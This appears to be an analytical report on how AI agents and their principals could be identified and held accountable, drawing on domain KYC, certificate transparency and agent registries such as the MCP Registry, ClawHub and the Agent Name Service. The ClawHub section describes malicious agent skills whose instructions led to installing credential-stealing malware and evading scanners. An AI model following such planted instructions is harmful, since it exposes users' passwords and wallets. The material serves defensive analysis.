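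A directive takes effect through national laws, and only four of the 27 member states had theirs ready by the October 2024 deadline. Germany's took effect on 6 December 2025, according to CircleID's *NIS2*, and nic.at's *NIS2 and NISG2026* gives 1 October 2026 as the date for Austria's. The laws also differ in substance because Article 28 doesn't specify who must verify which data, or how, as SIDN, the Dutch registry, complains in *Uniform implementation of NIS2 article 28 remains a long way off*. Moynihan expects some countries to adopt loose checks to attract domain companies, and some buyers to seek out loose checks.

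Denmark's domain registry, Punktum dk, checks buyers' identities more thoroughly than the law requires. According to the registry, Danish rules in force since January 2026 require a registrar to verify only an email address or a phone number. Punktum dk's *Data and ID verification of registrants* says that every new buyer with a Danish address must log in with MitID, the national digital identity. Foreign buyers go through a risk assessment, and those it flags must send photo ID, proof of address and a selfie. The registry suspends the domain names of anyone who misses the deadline of 25 or 30 days, and cancels them after another 30 days.

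Stricter identity checks from November 2017 led to the closure of more than 3,000 suspected scam shops on .dk domains, according to *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down*, an announcement by DIFO, the organization responsible for .dk. About 475 remained by March 2018, and about 50, or 0.12% of all .dk shops, remained after the checks were tightened further for foreign domain buyers. The figures come from a study that DIFO commissioned, and they don't show how many of the sellers reopened under another domain ending.

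The way DIFO closed the shops matters for agents because it did not have to prove that any of them was a scam. It asked the holders to identify themselves, and shut the names of those who could not or would not. Knowing its customers also helps Punktum dk somewhat later on. Its *dk a secure domain* reports that the registry contacted 953 holders about misuse of their names, and that the misuse usually stops soon afterwards. Many of those holders were probably careless or hacked, and a message was enough.

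The same approach has reached companies that rent out computers, where many agents run. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trains a large AI model that could aid cyberattacks. The identity checks came from a 2021 executive order and the reporting duty from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. In Europe, the hosting company Hetzner has introduced identity checks for new customers, according to webhosting.today's *NIS2 Is Reshaping Hosting Whether You Are Ready or Not* (2026).

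### One customer, thousands of agents

KYC checks depend on the customer staying around. A Danish domain buyer has weeks to produce documents, while an agent may be gone within a second. If a flour trader starts 5,000 agents in a morning to compare prices, a registry cannot examine each one, and the agents have no identity documents. The registry would have to treat the trader as the customer, check the trader once, as a bank does with a company, and attach agents to that record as they start and stop.

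The difficulty then becomes linking the trader to its agents. Hadfield and colleagues want a protocol that tracks an agent's genealogy and what each version may do. Suppose the bakery authorizes an agent to spend $4,000 and the agent makes nine copies of itself. Either all ten share one $4,000 limit, or the bakery has unknowingly approved $40,000. A shop could not find out which from a registry that recorded only the bakery's name.

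More than one party may also count as the customer. The bakery gave the order, but a software company built the agent and runs it. Hadfield and colleagues propose a profile that names both. It would identify the principal, the scope of the agent's authority and who granted it, and include an "agent bill of materials" listing the provider, the underlying AI models and the evaluations those models have been through. If the agent paid the wrong invoice, the mill could then see whether to call the bakery or the software company.

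Payment companies have started on a narrower version, which the industry calls "know your agent". Visa's signing keys for approved agents are one example, and Mastercard announced in 2025 that its Agent Pay programme would register and verify agents before they could pay. In both cases the bank that issued the card has already checked the cardholder, so the network's new task is to vouch for the agent and tie it to the card. A valid signature shows the mill that the network has approved the agent, but not whether the agent understood the bakery's instructions or whether a malicious web page has misled it since approval.

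The networks have an advantage over a general registry because they carry the payments. Visa can see an agent make 400 purchases in a minute, just as a bank can see Mill Invoices empty its account.

### Who may lift the pseudonym

Few principals would want their names attached to everything their agents do. The bakery may not want every flour merchant to know which others it has asked for prices. The main component of the design by Hadfield and colleagues is therefore the pairwise pseudonymous identifier. "Pairwise," a term from login systems, means that each counterparty gets a separate identifier. The mill would know the bakery's agent by one number and a rival mill would know it by another, so the two could not combine their records to work out who the customer is.

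A neutral third party would hold, in a data escrow, the records that connect the numbers to the bakery until due process of law required it to disclose some or all of them. To see them, the mill would probably have to persuade a court or the police that the agent had done damage.

The proposal doesn't specify how serious the harm must be, or which country's courts have jurisdiction when the bakery, the mill and the registry are in three different countries. Chan and colleagues treat who may ask for such data, and under what conditions, as an unsolved research question. They cite a precedent: internet providers can hand over a customer's details in a criminal investigation.

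Belgium's version of the EU's NIS2 directive lets the police, courts, intelligence services, cybersecurity and tax authorities and the business ministry request the personal data of domain holders, and it requires an answer within 24 hours in emergencies. This is faster than a lawsuit, but each additional authority with access weakens the protection a pseudonym gives. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity can expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. A principal who fears a tax office or a ministry would also have reason to keep their agents off the registry.

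Separate numbers also make it harder to spot abuse. Criminals sometimes split a large deposit into small ones so that no single transaction stands out. A dishonest principal could similarly use separate agents to send one false order to each of 500 mills. Each mill would see one bad order from an unfamiliar sender. Only the registry could discover that all 500 came from the same customer, and only if enough mills complained.

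The registry could act on that by disabling all of the customer's identifiers and refusing to issue new ones, while keeping the customer's name in escrow until a court asked for it. Hadfield and colleagues present the identifiers mainly as a way to trace harm, but blocking customers may prove more valuable, because it is fast and does not depend on finding a defendant with money.

### Scoring know-your-customer checks

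The table scores banks, and then a voluntary registry that made the same checks on the principals of agents.

| Condition | Banks | Voluntary registry of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to avoid | Mostly met, since lawful business needs an account, but cash and cryptocurrency remain | Unmet while counterparties may ignore the identifier |
| Knows who is responsible | Partly met, good for individuals and poor for companies with hidden owners | Partly met, with the same gap |
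| Learns of violations | Partly met, since a bank sees payments but often not the crime behind them | Weakly met, since it relies on complaints |
| Removal that hurts | Met, and it hurts lawful customers too | Depends on how many counterparties check |
| Reason to act | Met for paperwork, weaker for results | Weakly met without a legal duty |

Banks' checks are hard to avoid because nobody can lawfully set up a bank that skips them, whereas anyone can run an agent without registering it. Hadfield and colleagues doubt that governments could extend KYC to the whole economy, which they think would be onerous and hard to apply evenly. They would rather require more identification for riskier actions, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesizing biological materials. Banks already have to check whoever opens an account, and some hosting companies have begun to check whoever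 rents a machine. These businesses could require agents to be registered without waiting for all other businesses to do so.

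## What can certificate transparency enforce?

Certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for websites, have to publish nearly every certificate they issue. Under this system, called certificate transparency, anyone can search for mistakes, and browser makers drop authorities that make too many. By contrast, TD Bank failed to monitor its transactions properly for ten years, and its customers had no way to see that. Because certificate transparency exposes mistakes by the authorities themselves, it could be a model for supervising the operators of agent registries as well as the agents.

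### Why one bad authority endangers every site

When the bakery's owner opens mill.example in a browser, the mill's server sends a key for encrypting the connection. Someone who controls the café's Wi-Fi could intercept the connection and send their own key instead, and a browser that had never visited the mill before could not detect the swap. A certificate prevents this, because an authority is supposed to sign one for mill.example only after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Each browser has a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts, called a root store, and shows a warning if none of them signed the certificate.

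Nobody needs permission to become a certificate authority. Geoff Huston, chief scientist of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, says in iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* that the key question is who will trust an authority's certificates. On the web, that depends mostly on Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft, which maintain the main root stores.

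Any authority in a root store can sign certificates for any domain. Even if the mill buys its certificate from a careful authority, browsers would also accept one for mill.example from a careless authority that the mill has never heard of. Microsoft's programme includes well over 100 authorities from dozens of countries, according to the web security blog Unmitigated Risk (2025). In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued hundreds of certificates in other organizations' names. Someone used the fraudulent Google certificates to spy on people in Iran.

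Certificate transparency, developed after the DigiNotar attack, makes a certificate issued for eavesdropping hard to use in secret, but it doesn't stop an authority from issuing one. Unmitigated Risk's *Another CA Fails the Turing Test?* notes that no technical control inherently prevents this.

### A log of eight certificates

Certificate transparency depends on public logs that operators can add to but cannot alter unnoticed. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies how these logs work. They use a hash function, which turns any data into a short string of fixed length, typically 32 bytes. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and finding two inputs with the same hash is not feasible.

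Suppose a log holds eight certificates and the mill's is number 3. The operator hashes each certificate, then repeatedly joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one hash is left. The digits in the table show which certificates each hash covers.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | H12345678 |
| Groups of four | H1234, H5678 |
| Pairs | H12, H34, H56, H78 |
| Single certificates | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 |

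This structure is a Merkle tree. The operator regularly signs the root together with the number of entries and the time, producing a signed tree head. The root depends on every certificate below it, so changing any certificate changes the root.

The bakery can check that the mill's certificate is in the log without downloading the other seven. It computes H3 from the certificate, and the operator sends H4, H12 and H5678, which together are called an inclusion proof. The bakery hashes H3 with H4 to get H34, then H12 with H34 to get H1234, then H1234 with H5678 to get a root. If this matches the signed root, the certificate is in the log.

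Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of entries it can cover. Three hashes are enough for 8 entries, and 30 are enough for 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. At 32 bytes each, 30 hashes take up 960 bytes, while sending the hashes of all the certificates in a log that size would take about 34 gigabytes.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the bakery saved the signed root when the log had six certificates. That root was the hash of H1234 and H56. Now that the log has eight, the operator sends H1234, H56 and H78. The bakery hashes the first two together and checks the result against the old root. Then it hashes H56 with H78 to get H5678, hashes H1234 with H5678, and checks the result against the new root. If the operator had swapped certificate 2 since the bakery saved the old root, H1234 would be different, and no three hashes would produce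 both roots. For a billion entries the proof needs at most 31 hashes.

An operator could keep two versions of the log, one containing a forged certificate to show to victims and a clean one to show to the mill, and both would pass every test above. People would have to compare the signed tree heads they had received to discover the fraud. Laurie and colleagues leave the method of comparison to later work, and say that for now users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

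### Log operators, monitors and browsers

Before an authority issues the mill's certificate, it sends an advance version to several logs. Each log operator returns a signed timestamp, promising to add the entry within a set time. The authority puts the timestamps into the finished certificate.

The browser then checks for these timestamps. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires two for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and three for a longer one, from at least two log operators. Chrome doesn't load the page without them. Safari has a similar rule, and Firefox has had one on desktop computers since version 135 in February 2025, according to Mozilla's announcement, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (Keeler, 2025).

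Monitors are organizations or individuals that read every new entry in a log. The mill could run a monitor or subscribe to one, which would alert it to any certificate for mill.example that it hadn't ordered. It could then ask the authority to revoke the certificate, or complain to the browser makers. Nobody is required to do any of this, so a false certificate can go unnoticed in a public log.

Browsers check less than the design allows. Keeler explains that Firefox verifies the signatures on the timestamps but skips the Merkle proofs. Fetching a proof from the log would tell the log's operator which site the user was visiting. Firefox therefore accepts the operator's promise that a certificate will appear in the log, and an attacker can exploit the delay before it does. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a false certificate could be in use for up to twice the permitted delay before anyone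 could find it in the log. That is two days if the operator may take 24 hours. For a newer type of log, Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* caps the delay at one minute, which shortens the gap to two minutes.

Keeler largely agrees with an earlier critic that the design is complicated for the fairly weak security it provides in practice, but still thinks it is useful. Its main strength is that an attacker needs a bad certificate authority and two dishonest log operators to hide a certificate from the public.

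Google also decides which logs Chrome accepts. It tests logs before admitting them and keeps testing them afterwards, and its policy allows it to remove a log "at any time, and for any reason". Firefox takes its list of logs from Google, so Google's decisions apply there too.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public service at 1.1.1.1 that answers DNS lookups for millions of devices. Anyone impersonating it could send a bakery looking for mill.example to a false address. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 between February 2024 and August 2025 without Cloudflare's permission.

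An attacker would have needed one of the certificates and its private key, a way to intercept the traffic, and a victim whose software trusted Fina. Microsoft's root store included Fina by default, but those of Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates. Fina told Cloudflare that staff had typed the wrong address while testing their own systems. It also said it had destroyed the keys immediately, which Cloudflare could not verify. The certificates look like tests, since one names a fictional company called TEST D.D. and most of the domains listed in them do not exist.

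Fina had entered the certificates in public logs, so anyone could have found them. Fina revoked five within about half an hour of issuing them and another four after roughly three to six weeks, but it didn't alert Cloudflare. The other three were still valid on 3 September 2025, when *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) described them on a Mozilla mailing list. Fina had issued the first certificate more than 18 months earlier.

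Cloudflare should have been the first to notice the certificates, because it runs logs itself and offers its customers a monitoring service. It admits that its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, that it had not filtered alerts enough for staff to keep up with them, and that because of the noise it had not switched on alerts for all its own domains. Its staff also misjudged two warnings that arrived through its bug-reporting channel on 2 and 3 September. If a company that specializes in this can miss twelve certificates, companies without that expertise would probably miss them too.

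The response was fast once the case was public. Cloudflare opened an incident a little over an hour after its team noticed Zhang's message, and Microsoft began blocking the certificates that evening. Fina revoked the last three the next morning. Meanwhile, other readers of the mailing list searched the logs for more of Fina's mistakes and soon found a suspicious certificate for 2.2.2.2, which belongs to Oracle, and several for private network addresses or names containing spaces.

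Auditors had apparently missed all of this. Unmitigated Risk says the norm is to review about 3% of an authority's certificates, and that the authority picks the sample. Even a random 3% sample would have had only about a 31% chance of including at least one of the twelve (1 − 0.97¹²). A public log is a better check than an audit here because an outsider can search all the certificates for a particular error.

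But Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky. Most DNS software, unlike browsers, does not require certificates to be logged. A dishonest authority would have kept certificates like Fina's out of the logs, and they would still have worked for DNS on Windows.

### How Chrome drops an authority

On 30 May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from two authorities, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites a pattern of compliance failures, broken promises to improve, and no measurable progress after publicly disclosed incidents. Google also applied the general test that an authority must bring Chrome's users more value than risk.

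The Stack (2025), a technology news site, reports that Chunghwa issued 12,911 faulty certificates in 2024, then resisted calls to revoke them by the industry's deadline, warning that doing so could crash air traffic control and bring down parts of the power grid. Chunghwa's customers would have had to replace their certificates quickly, and some could not do so automatically.

Google avoided a similar disruption by using the logs. Chrome kept accepting a certificate from either authority until it expired, provided its earliest log timestamp was no later than 31 July 2025. For certificates with later timestamps, Chrome shows a full-page warning by default. If the mill had bought a Netlock certificate on 20 July, it would have had until that certificate expired to find another supplier. An authority can put a false date on its own certificate, but it can't change a timestamp signed by someone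 else. Companies can still choose to accept the two authorities on their own machines.

This kind of phase-out will get faster as certificates' lifetimes get shorter. The industry has limited new certificates to 200 days since March 2026, and the limit will drop to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. After that, if Chrome rejected an authority, the last of its certificates that Chrome still accepted would expire within seven weeks.

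The Chrome Root Program (2024), the Google team that manages Chrome's list, says it does not usually act on a single failure. Except in egregious cases, it says, it considers the wider context, including whether an authority understands what went wrong and has kept its earlier commitments. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) describes authorities that argue for changing the rules during an incident. Chunghwa did something similar.

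Browser makers have also acted against large authorities. Google took the same step against Entrust in 2024, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, in 2017 after browser makers rejected its certificates.

A more recent case involved a breach with no victim. Since 15 June 2026, Chrome has required the authorities on its list to keep website certificates separate from other kinds, such as those for smart cards. On 10 July Google told the Spanish authority Firmaprofesional that it had broken the rule and set a cut-off date of 30 September. Writing on the company's behalf in *Firmaprofesional*, clopez (2026) reported that the company had twice confirmed that it had read the policy and intended to comply, but had never made a plan to meet the deadline. The company did not contest the decision and moved its website certificates to DigiCert by the end of August.

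Domain registration is enforced very differently, since ICANN rarely does more than send registrars notices. Google can drop a certificate authority without a breach of contract, because Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) lets it decide at its own discretion which certificate authorities Chrome trusts. Dropping one does little harm to Google, since websites can buy certificates from another, while a bad certificate harms people who use Chrome.

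Google has a conflict of interest, though, because it runs its own certificate authority, which accounted for 8.88% of live certificates in September 2025, according to Unmitigated Risk. When Chrome drops an authority, that authority's customers have to move to a competitor, and Google is one of the options. Public incident reports make it harder for Google to abuse its power to drop authorities, because outsiders can compare how it treats similar failures.

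### What a log cannot show

The fraudster behind mill-invoices.example can get a valid certificate in minutes. The certificate authority confirms that the fraudster controls the domain and enters the certificate in the logs, so browsers show no warning. Bakeries still lose money even though every part of the system has worked correctly.

Some authorities sell "extended validation" certificates, which also verify a company's legal identity. These have fallen to about 4% of certificates issued, according to Unmitigated Risk, which says they misled users. In 2017 a security researcher registered a company with the same name as the payment firm Stripe and obtained one of these certificates for it. The certificate was accurate, but visitors could easily have mistaken the site for the payment firm's.

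The log can still help find fraud. The certificate for mill-invoices.example is public, perhaps before the first fake invoice goes out, so the mill could set up a monitor to search for new names that resemble its own. Someone would have to look at the site behind any match, because the domain could belong to the mill's own accountant.

An agent registry could try to log behaviour as well. Laurie and colleagues point out that their method works for any kind of data, so a provider could log every payment its agent makes. The log would prove that nobody had changed the records afterwards, but not that they were true. The provider could also leave out embarrassing payments. Leaving a certificate out of the log doesn't work on the web, because a site must show its certificate to every visitor and the browser can reject it if the log's timestamps are missing, whereas no counterparty has to see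 a record of an agent's past behaviour.

### Scoring certificate transparency

The system controls certificate authorities well but has poor control over the websites that hold the certificates, so the table scores the two separately.

| Condition | Control of authorities | Control of websites |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to avoid | Met in the main browsers, weaker in other software | Partly met, since a site needs a certificate but can choose among many authorities |
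| Knows who is responsible | Met, since authorities are audited companies | Mostly unmet, since most certificates show only control of a domain |
| Learns of violations | Mostly met, though nobody acted on Fina for 18 months | Unmet, since logs do not record conduct |
| Removal that hurts | Met, since few sites would buy a certificate that Chrome rejects | Mostly unmet for fraudsters, who can buy a new domain |
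| Reason to act | Mostly met, though Google also runs an authority | Weakly met, since authorities mainly have to check control of the domain |

The first column is more promising for agents. A registry operator that vouches for agents is much like a certificate authority, and a public log would let outsiders check which agents it had admitted. This would also address the problem of registries selling entries to anyone who pays, which was the main weakness among domain registrars.

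### Who would be the browser?

Fina's certificates were in public logs for months without consequence. Chunghwa lost its market because Google controls software that most of Chunghwa's customers needed to reach. To be enforceable, a log of agents would also need someone who controls software that the agents' operators need to reach.

For the services that agents call, the closest equivalent to the browser is the host, which controls the agent's connections. The makers of popular hosts could block any payment service that had no entry in a recognized log. But while few people write their own browser, many developers write their own agent software and could leave the check out. Cloudflare's experience with DNS software suggests that many would, unless common programming tools ran the check by default.

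Services would have to check that agents are logged when the agents call them. The existing system gives them little to copy, because Laurie and colleagues leave certificates that identify callers out of the logs. They consider connecting to a false server the greater danger. The mill could turn away unlogged agents itself, but a card network, or a company like Cloudflare that screens traffic for many sites, could do so for thousands of mills at once.

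Web browsers took years to adopt certificate transparency. According to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*, Chrome at first required logging only for extended validation certificates and those issued by Symantec, then for all certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Firefox began requiring logging nearly seven years later. A registry of AI agents could likewise start with those that make payments, since card networks already have the leverage to require registration and a reason to use it.

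The designers of an agent log could also build in logging from the start, which the web had to add later. *Merkle Tree Certificates*, a draft standard by Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), makes logging part of issuing a certificate. Clements says in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (2026) that Chrome will rely on such certificates for the coming generation of encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

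Unlike websites, some agents would be gone before a log operator with a one-minute deadline had to add them. The log, like a know-your-customer check, would therefore have to cover the principal or provider rather than the agent.

The other difficulty is privacy. Web certificate logs already reveal domain names that their owners might have preferred to keep private. A public log of agents by principal would show competitors which businesses use which agents, and would defeat the purpose of the pseudonymous identifiers that Hadfield and colleagues propose. If the log held only pseudonyms, though, the bakery could not recognize an agent that a fraudster had registered in its name. It could ask the registry operator for a private list of the entries under its name, but then it would have to trust the operator, which a public log is meant to make unnecessary.

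## What do today's agent registries check?

Most agent registries check that the applicant controls a domain name or an online account. This is the easiest of the checks they could have copied from domain registrars, banks and certificate authorities. Some also scan for harmful code or keep a public log. Few check how an agent or service behaves after it is registered.

### Getting a name on the MCP Registry

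Suppose the mill applies for an entry in the official MCP Registry, which Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft back, so that bakeries' agents can find its payment server. An entry's name starts with the owner's domain written backwards, so if the mill's domain is mill.example, the name might be example.mill/payments. The mill proves that it controls the domain through its DNS settings or its website. A developer without a domain can use a GitHub account instead.

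The mill then submits a short file with the server's name, a description, and instructions for connecting to or installing it. If the server is a program that users install, the file points to a copy on a software-hosting site such as npm or Docker Hub. The Model Context Protocol project leaves scanning the code to others.

The name check stops a stranger from publishing as example.mill, but a fraudster who owns mill-invoices.example can still list example.mill-invoices/payments, and an agent searching for a way to pay the mill's invoices could easily pick that listing. *The State of MCP Registries*, a review by the security company SafeDep, reports that look-alike names remain a problem despite the ownership checks. It also reports many duplicate entries, which publishers' automated build systems create.

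The registry also has to check that the publisher controls the software, or the fraudster could list the mill's program as his own. If the software is a container image, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run, the registry fetches the image and looks for a label containing the entry's name. Only someone who controls the image can add that label.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026), a record in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in this check. If the site hosting an image returned a "too many requests" error, the registry's software skipped the label check and accepted the entry, so any logged-in publisher could attach their own name to somebody else's image. For every other kind of package, an error at this point stopped publication. Version 1.7.9 of the software fixed the flaw.

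INCIBE lists the severity as low, at 3.5 out of 10, probably because the attacker could not change what was in the image. The flaw matters more for accountability, because the registry could have named a stranger as the publisher of the mill's software. The hosting site was also most likely to refuse requests when the registry was handling many submissions, as it would be during a flood of bad entries.

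### What the MCP Registry removes

The Model Context Protocol registry is "quite permissive," according to its moderation policy. The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work, but they keep servers that are buggy, duplicate others or have security vulnerabilities. If a researcher showed that the mill's payment server let strangers read customers' invoices, the maintainers would therefore leave the entry up.

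When the maintainers remove an entry, they mark it "deleted", but anyone can still read it through the registry's programming interface except in extreme cases. Publishers can appeal by opening an issue on GitHub. Under the policy, users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation" because the project depends on community support and has limited capacity to moderate.

The registry has become too large for manual review. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, counted 49,562 entries on 24 October 2026, of which 31,326 were active and gave a web address that software could contact directly. The researchers chose 1,000 of these at random and sent each server an opening message. Forty were unreachable. If the sample is typical, about 1,250 entries pointed to unreachable servers in October, although the registry's policy is to remove servers that do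 not function. A month later, 119 servers in the sample were unreachable, including 34 of the original forty, though some of the 119 may have had only a temporary fault.

In October, 626 of the 1,000 servers responded without requiring a login, and 292 required one. The researchers did not try to use any tools, so some of the 626 may require a login for that.

The study also shows that service operators adopt voluntary changes slowly. In November, 73% of the servers whose version the researchers could determine still did not support the version of MCP released in July. Over the month, 27 of 422 such servers added support for it, and 16 of those 27 shared one domain. A registry operator who relied on members to adopt a safety measure voluntarily would probably wait a long time, and would do best to start with the companies that run many servers.

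### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is a marketplace for add-ons to OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own machines. The add-ons are called skills. Each one contains a file of instructions, in ordinary language, that an agent can follow to do a new task, and some also contain code.

In early 2026 Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, used an OpenClaw agent to review all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and then validated its findings himself. Koi (2026) reported 341 malicious skills (12%). All but six appeared to come from one campaign.

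A typical malicious skill was presented as a tool for summarizing YouTube videos or tracking a cryptocurrency wallet, and its documentation looked professional. Its "Prerequisites" section included an instruction to install another program first. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners cannot look inside. On a Mac, the instructions led to Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

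To publish a skill, the attackers needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old (*Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026). By 5 February another security team had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Before they published, nothing distinguished these accounts from those of honest newcomers. The attackers also inflated their skills' download counts and ratings to rank them above legitimate ones.

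Koi sent ClawHub its list for removal but kept finding more as the marketplace grew. By 16 February its count had reached 824. The other team's earlier figure was higher, so the two probably counted differently.

OpenClaw responded by having the scanning service VirusTotal check every skill published to ClawHub. ClawHub also added its own scanner, ClawScan, and blocks downloads of skills that the scanners flag as malicious, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. The attacker behind one of them had deliberately made the file too large for the scanners to examine. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

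The evidence on the speed of removal is rougher. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) describes a scan of the 66,157 skills that ClawHub listed on 20 April. The researchers' tool marked 2,473 as suspicious. After running these and reviewing them by hand, they confirmed 627 as malicious, slightly under 1% of the marketplace. On 15 July they could still identify 23 of the 627 in ClawHub's records, all with a warning label.

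Hundreds of malicious skills were still listed more than two months after scanning began, though ClawHub may have been blocking people from downloading them. Most then disappeared within the next 86 days. Even if they disappeared at the start of that period, that might have been too slow, since a skill that steals passwords needs to run only once.

Automatic removal would have been faster but would have affected many honest publishers. For each skill that the researchers confirmed as malicious, the tool had marked about three that they did not. It marked fewer than 3% of the apparently harmless skills, but these outnumbered the malicious ones by about a hundred to one. An operator that scans a large marketplace therefore needs people to review the results.

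Skills are also hard to scan because most are only text. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found code files in about 10% of the skills it collected at the end of May. In the others, an attack has to be in the wording of the instructions. Scanners that use a language model to read the instructions can catch many of these attacks, but in a test on 234 skills, results varied a lot between scanners.

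Checking the publishers might have worked better than reading the skills. Two accounts published 88% of the 627 confirmed malicious skills. If ClawHub had limited how many skills a new account could publish, or verified the identity of bulk publishers, the attackers would have needed far more accounts. Bulk buyers also cause much of the abuse in domain registration.

### Registering under the Agent Name Service

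The MCP Registry checks names, and ClawHub scans content. The Agent Name Service (ANS) combines proof of domain ownership with certificates and a transparency log. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) set out the design in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, a draft they submitted to the IETF as individuals. No IETF working group has adopted it, and its six-month term ended on 15 October 2026. But GoDaddy, the registrar where Courtney works, already runs a registry based on ANS.

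The draft opens with the example of a company whose payment agent has to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An impostor may have registered a domain that resembles the supplier's and obtained a valid certificate for it. Or the supplier may be genuine but have changed its agent's AI model since its last security audit.

Say that the supplier owns supplier.example. It would register its agent as follows.

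1. The supplier sends a registration authority the agent's domain, its version number and at least one address where other agents can call it.
2. The authority tests whether the supplier controls the domain by asking for a change to its DNS records or website. Certificate authorities use the same automated test.
3. The authority obtains two certificates for the agent. A public certificate authority issues the server certificate, which covers the domain and stays the same when the software changes. A private authority issues the identity certificate, which covers one version of the agent and contains a name such as ans://v1.0.0.supplier.example. Industry rules forbid public authorities to put names of this kind in their certificates.
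4. The registration authority signs a record of the registration and sends it to a transparency log, which uses the same kind of Merkle tree as the logs for web certificates.
5. The authority then delivers the two certificates, and the supplier adds DNS records that tell callers where to connect, link to the log entry and give the fingerprint (a hash) of the server certificate.

Any change to the agent's code or configuration requires a new version number, registration and identity certificate. The designers provide software that handles all three with one command. If version 1.0.1 is faulty, the supplier re-releases the old code as 1.0.2 and revokes 1.0.1, which keeps the version history in order. The authority sets no deadline for retiring old versions, so a supplier could leave an outdated one running for years.

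### Three levels of verification

Before paying, the company's agent decides how much to check.

| Level | What the payment agent checks | What this guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The server certificate is valid | A stranger intercepting the connection |
| Silver | The certificate also matches the fingerprint in the supplier's DNS records | A certificate issued by mistake, like Fina's for 1.1.1.1 |
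| Gold | The registration is also in the log | A registration that someone has forged or altered |

The levels describe what the caller checked, not the quality of the agent, so two callers can reach different levels with the same supplier. Silver works only if the supplier's DNS records are digitally signed (DNSSEC). If they aren't, the payment agent must use the ordinary certificate check instead. If the log is unreachable, the payment agent falls back to Silver and records the downgrade.

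ANS can also identify callers, which most registries of services are not designed to do. The payment agent can present its own identity certificate, which shows the supplier the agent's domain and version. If the agent is acting for a person, that person's authorization is sent separately.

### What a Gold check proves

If the supplier's agent passes at Gold, the company knows that whoever controls supplier.example declared version 1.0.0 on a certain date and that nobody has changed the record since.

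This does not rule out the impostor, because registration requires only control of a domain. A fraudster who owns payments-supplier.example can also register an agent that passes at Gold. The payment agent is safe if it already has the right domain, perhaps from a contract. Otherwise it needs evidence of the supplier's legal identity. The supplier can add a Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for organizations, or buy a certificate that covers its legal name. But both are optional, and the only benefit is a better score from services that rate agents. The log also shows when an agent first registered. If a supplier of ten years appears to have registered its first agent yesterday, the company should probably phone the supplier before sending $50,000.

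ANS also cannot prove which software is running. A supplier is supposed to register every change, but one that replaces the AI model and keeps the old version number still passes all three levels of checks. The draft's monitoring service compares the agent's DNS records and published description with the log but does not inspect the agent's code. Courtney and colleagues leave proof of the running code to future work, which might use secure hardware or cryptographic proofs. If the supplier is honest, the version number still lets the company see that the audit covered 1.0.0 and that the agent is now 1.1.0.

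The scheme also does not establish whether version 1.0.0 is safe. Courtney and colleagues write that the authority answers one question, "Who are you?" They leave security audits to outside assessors and judgments about conduct to rating services, which would draw on records of transactions and disputes.

GoDaddy's marketing is less careful. *Discover Verified AI Agents* says that registered agents are trustworthy because they have passed domain validation, received certificates and entered the log, but the fraudster's agent would also meet those conditions.

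### The draft's own chokepoints

Courtney and colleagues write that "two chokepoints define trust flow": the registration authority, where identities enter the system, and the transparency log, where the evidence becomes available. They are describing the architecture rather than proposing to police agents, but an authority that can revoke an agent's identity certificate has some of the power that enforcement would need.

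The draft's grounds for revocation are narrow. The supplier can request revocation when it retires an agent. The authority must revoke a registration if control of the domain passes to someone else, which it checks at each renewal and new version. It also revokes registrations when a domain repeatedly fails the ownership test.

A lesser sanction, suppression, applies when monitors find that an agent's live records no longer match the log. The authority cannot act on a single monitor's report and must confirm the mismatch itself. It then publishes a notice, and search services that follow the log drop the agent from their results. Unlike revocation, suppression can be reversed. The draft sets a five-minute target for a revocation to reach anyone who checks certificates.

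Harmful conduct is not among these grounds. If the supplier's agent sent 10,000 false invoices while its domain and records stayed the same, the draft would give the authority no grounds to act. An authority could add harmful conduct to its own terms and use the same procedure.

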